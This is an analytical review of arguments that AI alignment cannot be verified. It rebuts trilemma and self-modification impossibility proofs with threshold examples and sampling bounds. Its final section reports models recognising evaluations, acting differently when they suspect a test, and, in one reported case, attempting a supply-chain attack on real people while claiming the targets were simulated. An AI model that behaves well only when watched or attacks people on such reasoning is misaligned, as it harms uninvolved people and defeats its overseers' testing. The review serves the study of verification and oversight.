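Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time) all at once. Agarwal derives this "trilemma" from two theorems. The first relies on the NP-hardness of verifying feed-forward networks and, for Turing-complete systems, on Rice's theorem. The second is that a tractable verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, so some misaligned system will match an aligned one on all of them.

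Agarwal illustrates both theorems with a simple family of systems. The input x is a number between 0 and 1, and each system has a threshold θ:

f(x) = 1 if x > θ, and 0 otherwise.

A system counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05, which means it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the inputs. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when 0.04 < x ≤ 0.06. Agarwal places all the queries outside that interval and concludes, "No finite verifier distinguishes the aligned system from the misaligned one."

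But a verifier that knows the definition of "aligned" would query x = 0.05.

| θ | Aligned? | Output at x = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.05 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.06 | No | 0 |

An output of 1 proves that θ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 proves that it is at least 0.05. Certifying a system when the output is 1 is therefore sound, takes one query, and misses only the aligned system with θ exactly 0.05. More queries cannot fix that, because for any finite set of them, some θ slightly above 0.05 gives the same outputs as 0.05. This borderline case is the only obstacle to a perfect test, and a small tolerance removes it. If "aligned" meant θ < 0.05 instead, a single query would be both sound and complete.

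The general proof has a related gap. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, two systems with different alignment scores can agree on all of them. The proof requires one of these systems to be aligned and the other misaligned, but different scores don't guarantee this. For example, the systems with θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.02 agree at x = 0.05 and have different scores, but both are aligned.

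Agarwal also tries to calculate how much a verifier must miss. According to the coverage-gap proposition, for any verifier that makes n queries, the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems can be placed so that the verifier rejects aligned systems across an interval at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide. This result depends on choosing the queries first and then putting the boundary in the middle of the largest gap between them. In practice, people define what they want to verify before they start, so they can put a query at the boundary. Agarwal's example has nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, with the boundary at 0.05. Moving the first query to 0.05 almost eliminates the problem.

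Even if the verifier learns the boundary only afterwards, the proposition holds only for queries chosen all at once. A verifier that chooses each query after seeing the previous answers can halve the range of possible thresholds θ each time. Ten queries narrow θ to an interval about 0.001 wide, so the verifier misses at most that much, compared with the proposition's minimum of 1/22, or about 0.045.

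The proof of the second theorem has a more basic problem. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes it can only run the system on chosen inputs. A verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05 directly. Interval analysis and linear bound propagation likewise read a network's weights instead of testing inputs one by one.

Agarwal's own experiment uses a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval analysis proved this property for boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region and failed for those covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal presents the failure as the gap that the second theorem predicts. But the successful proofs cover infinitely many inputs, and the failures may have other causes. Interval bounds are loose, and the network was only 95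 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false in parts of the region. An exact check would be easy, because 32 neurons divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each.

The first theorem alone still supports a weaker trilemma. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is both sound and complete for all ReLU networks. Agarwal argues that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP, but in that case a polynomial-time algorithm could verify these networks exactly by reading their weights. The second theorem's conclusion holds for testers who can only run a system and know nothing that limits its behaviour between tests.

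The surviving trilemma concerns the worst case across all networks, so it does not show that any particular aligned network cannot be certified. Agarwal accepts that verifiers can have any two of the three properties and that undecidability does not apply to deployed language models. Agarwal recommends that safety claims specify which property is given up and which inputs are covered. For example, OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content applied to an internal test set and did not bound the model's behaviour on other inputs.

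### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about a system may no longer apply once the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this defeats Melo and colleagues' proposal. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that any one finite system is decidable, but self-modification could produce any other finite system next. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Like Rice's theorem, however, this only rules out a general procedure that works for every case, and a particular statement may still have a short proof.

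Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate. The argument relies on a theorem that if a rule for self-modification turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether the next modification will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that the next version's safety is undecidable even when we know the current version is safe.

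The paper's example contradicts this conclusion. In it, "safe" means halting on every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that can halt only on input 0. So if we know that the current version is safe, we know that the next one is not. The only undecidable question is whether the current version is safe.

With some other rules, the next version's safety is undecidable, but designers can choose the rule. Suppose "safe" means never outputting a number above 100. A system could be allowed to rewrite everything except a final step that replaces larger numbers with 100. Every version would then be safe, even if the system kept changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting self-modification can avoid the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement.

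The paper's result on testing concerns *bounded verification schemes*, which observe a system's behaviour at each stage on a finite set of inputs determined by a rule fixed in advance. A scheme is *faithful* if it never rejects a system that behaves correctly on all of those inputs. For any faithful scheme, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that behaves correctly on the inputs the scheme will examine and incorrectly on all others. The scheme certifies this system at every stage, however often the system changes.

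As in Agarwal's proposition, the scheme is fixed first, and the system is then built to fool it. A different scheme that examined even one other input would expose the same system. A system with only one bad input would be harder to catch, but random sampling could still bound how often it fails. The theorem also does not apply to verifiers that read code. Gumbau Mezquita claims that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour, but reading one line of code is enough to show that the system with the final step never outputs a number above 100. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that whether a deployed system ever evades its verifier in this way is an empirical question.

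The same paper argues that an AI system must be as powerful as another to supervise it adequately, and so needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be much simpler than the system that finds them. The supervisor could require a proof of safety with each action, an arrangement called *proof-carrying code*. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this would block safe actions whose proofs are too complex, but blocking them makes the system less useful without making it less safe.

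### What remains difficult without the theorems

None of these replies makes it easy to show that a real AI system is safe. The impossibility proofs all assume that someone has already defined safety. Alfonseca and colleagues describe this as a best-case scenario, and Melo and colleagues take the judge function as given. Without a definition, Rice's theorem does not apply, but there is also no defined property to estimate. Testers therefore rely on a substitute, such as another model that grades the answers. Suppose that 1 per cent of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and that the grader misses a fifth of those and raises no false alarms. The estimated rate will converge to 0.8 per cent, and more samples will increase testers' confidence in that figure without correcting the error.

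The inputs a system will receive in deployment are also uncertain. Agarwal suggests verifying a system only on a limited region that represents its expected use, but concedes that making sure the region covers real use is harder than the verification itself. Sampling has the same problem when nobody knows the deployment input distribution.

If even one failure is unacceptable, sampling may be impractical even when the distribution is known. Suppose a system will perform N actions and we want at most a 1 per cent chance that any of them is catastrophic. If the actions are independent, the failure probability per action must be about 0.01/N or less. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300N tests without a failure, which is 300 times the number of actions the system will perform.

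### Models that suspect a test

Sampling also assumes that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

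A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently, but if it does behave differently, even a large sample may reveal very little. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure. If it behaves the same way in use, its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But suppose it suspected a test in 96 per cent of those runs and behaves well whenever it is suspicious. Only the other 120 runs are evidence about its behaviour when it is not suspicious, and they only show, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is then below 2.5 per cent. This bound also assumes that testers can identify those 120 runs and that the runs resemble ordinary use.

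It would therefore help to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in one. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

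Anthropic examined signals inside Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test seemed to influence a specific choice in 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these percentages don't measure whether the influence improved or worsened the behaviour, or by how much, so we cannot use them to correct an estimated failure rate.

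A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which spreads through software that others rely on, against real people uninvolved in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

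A proof that covers every input holds whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large language model, but a filter that checks every output has the same advantage for any harm its judge can recognise.
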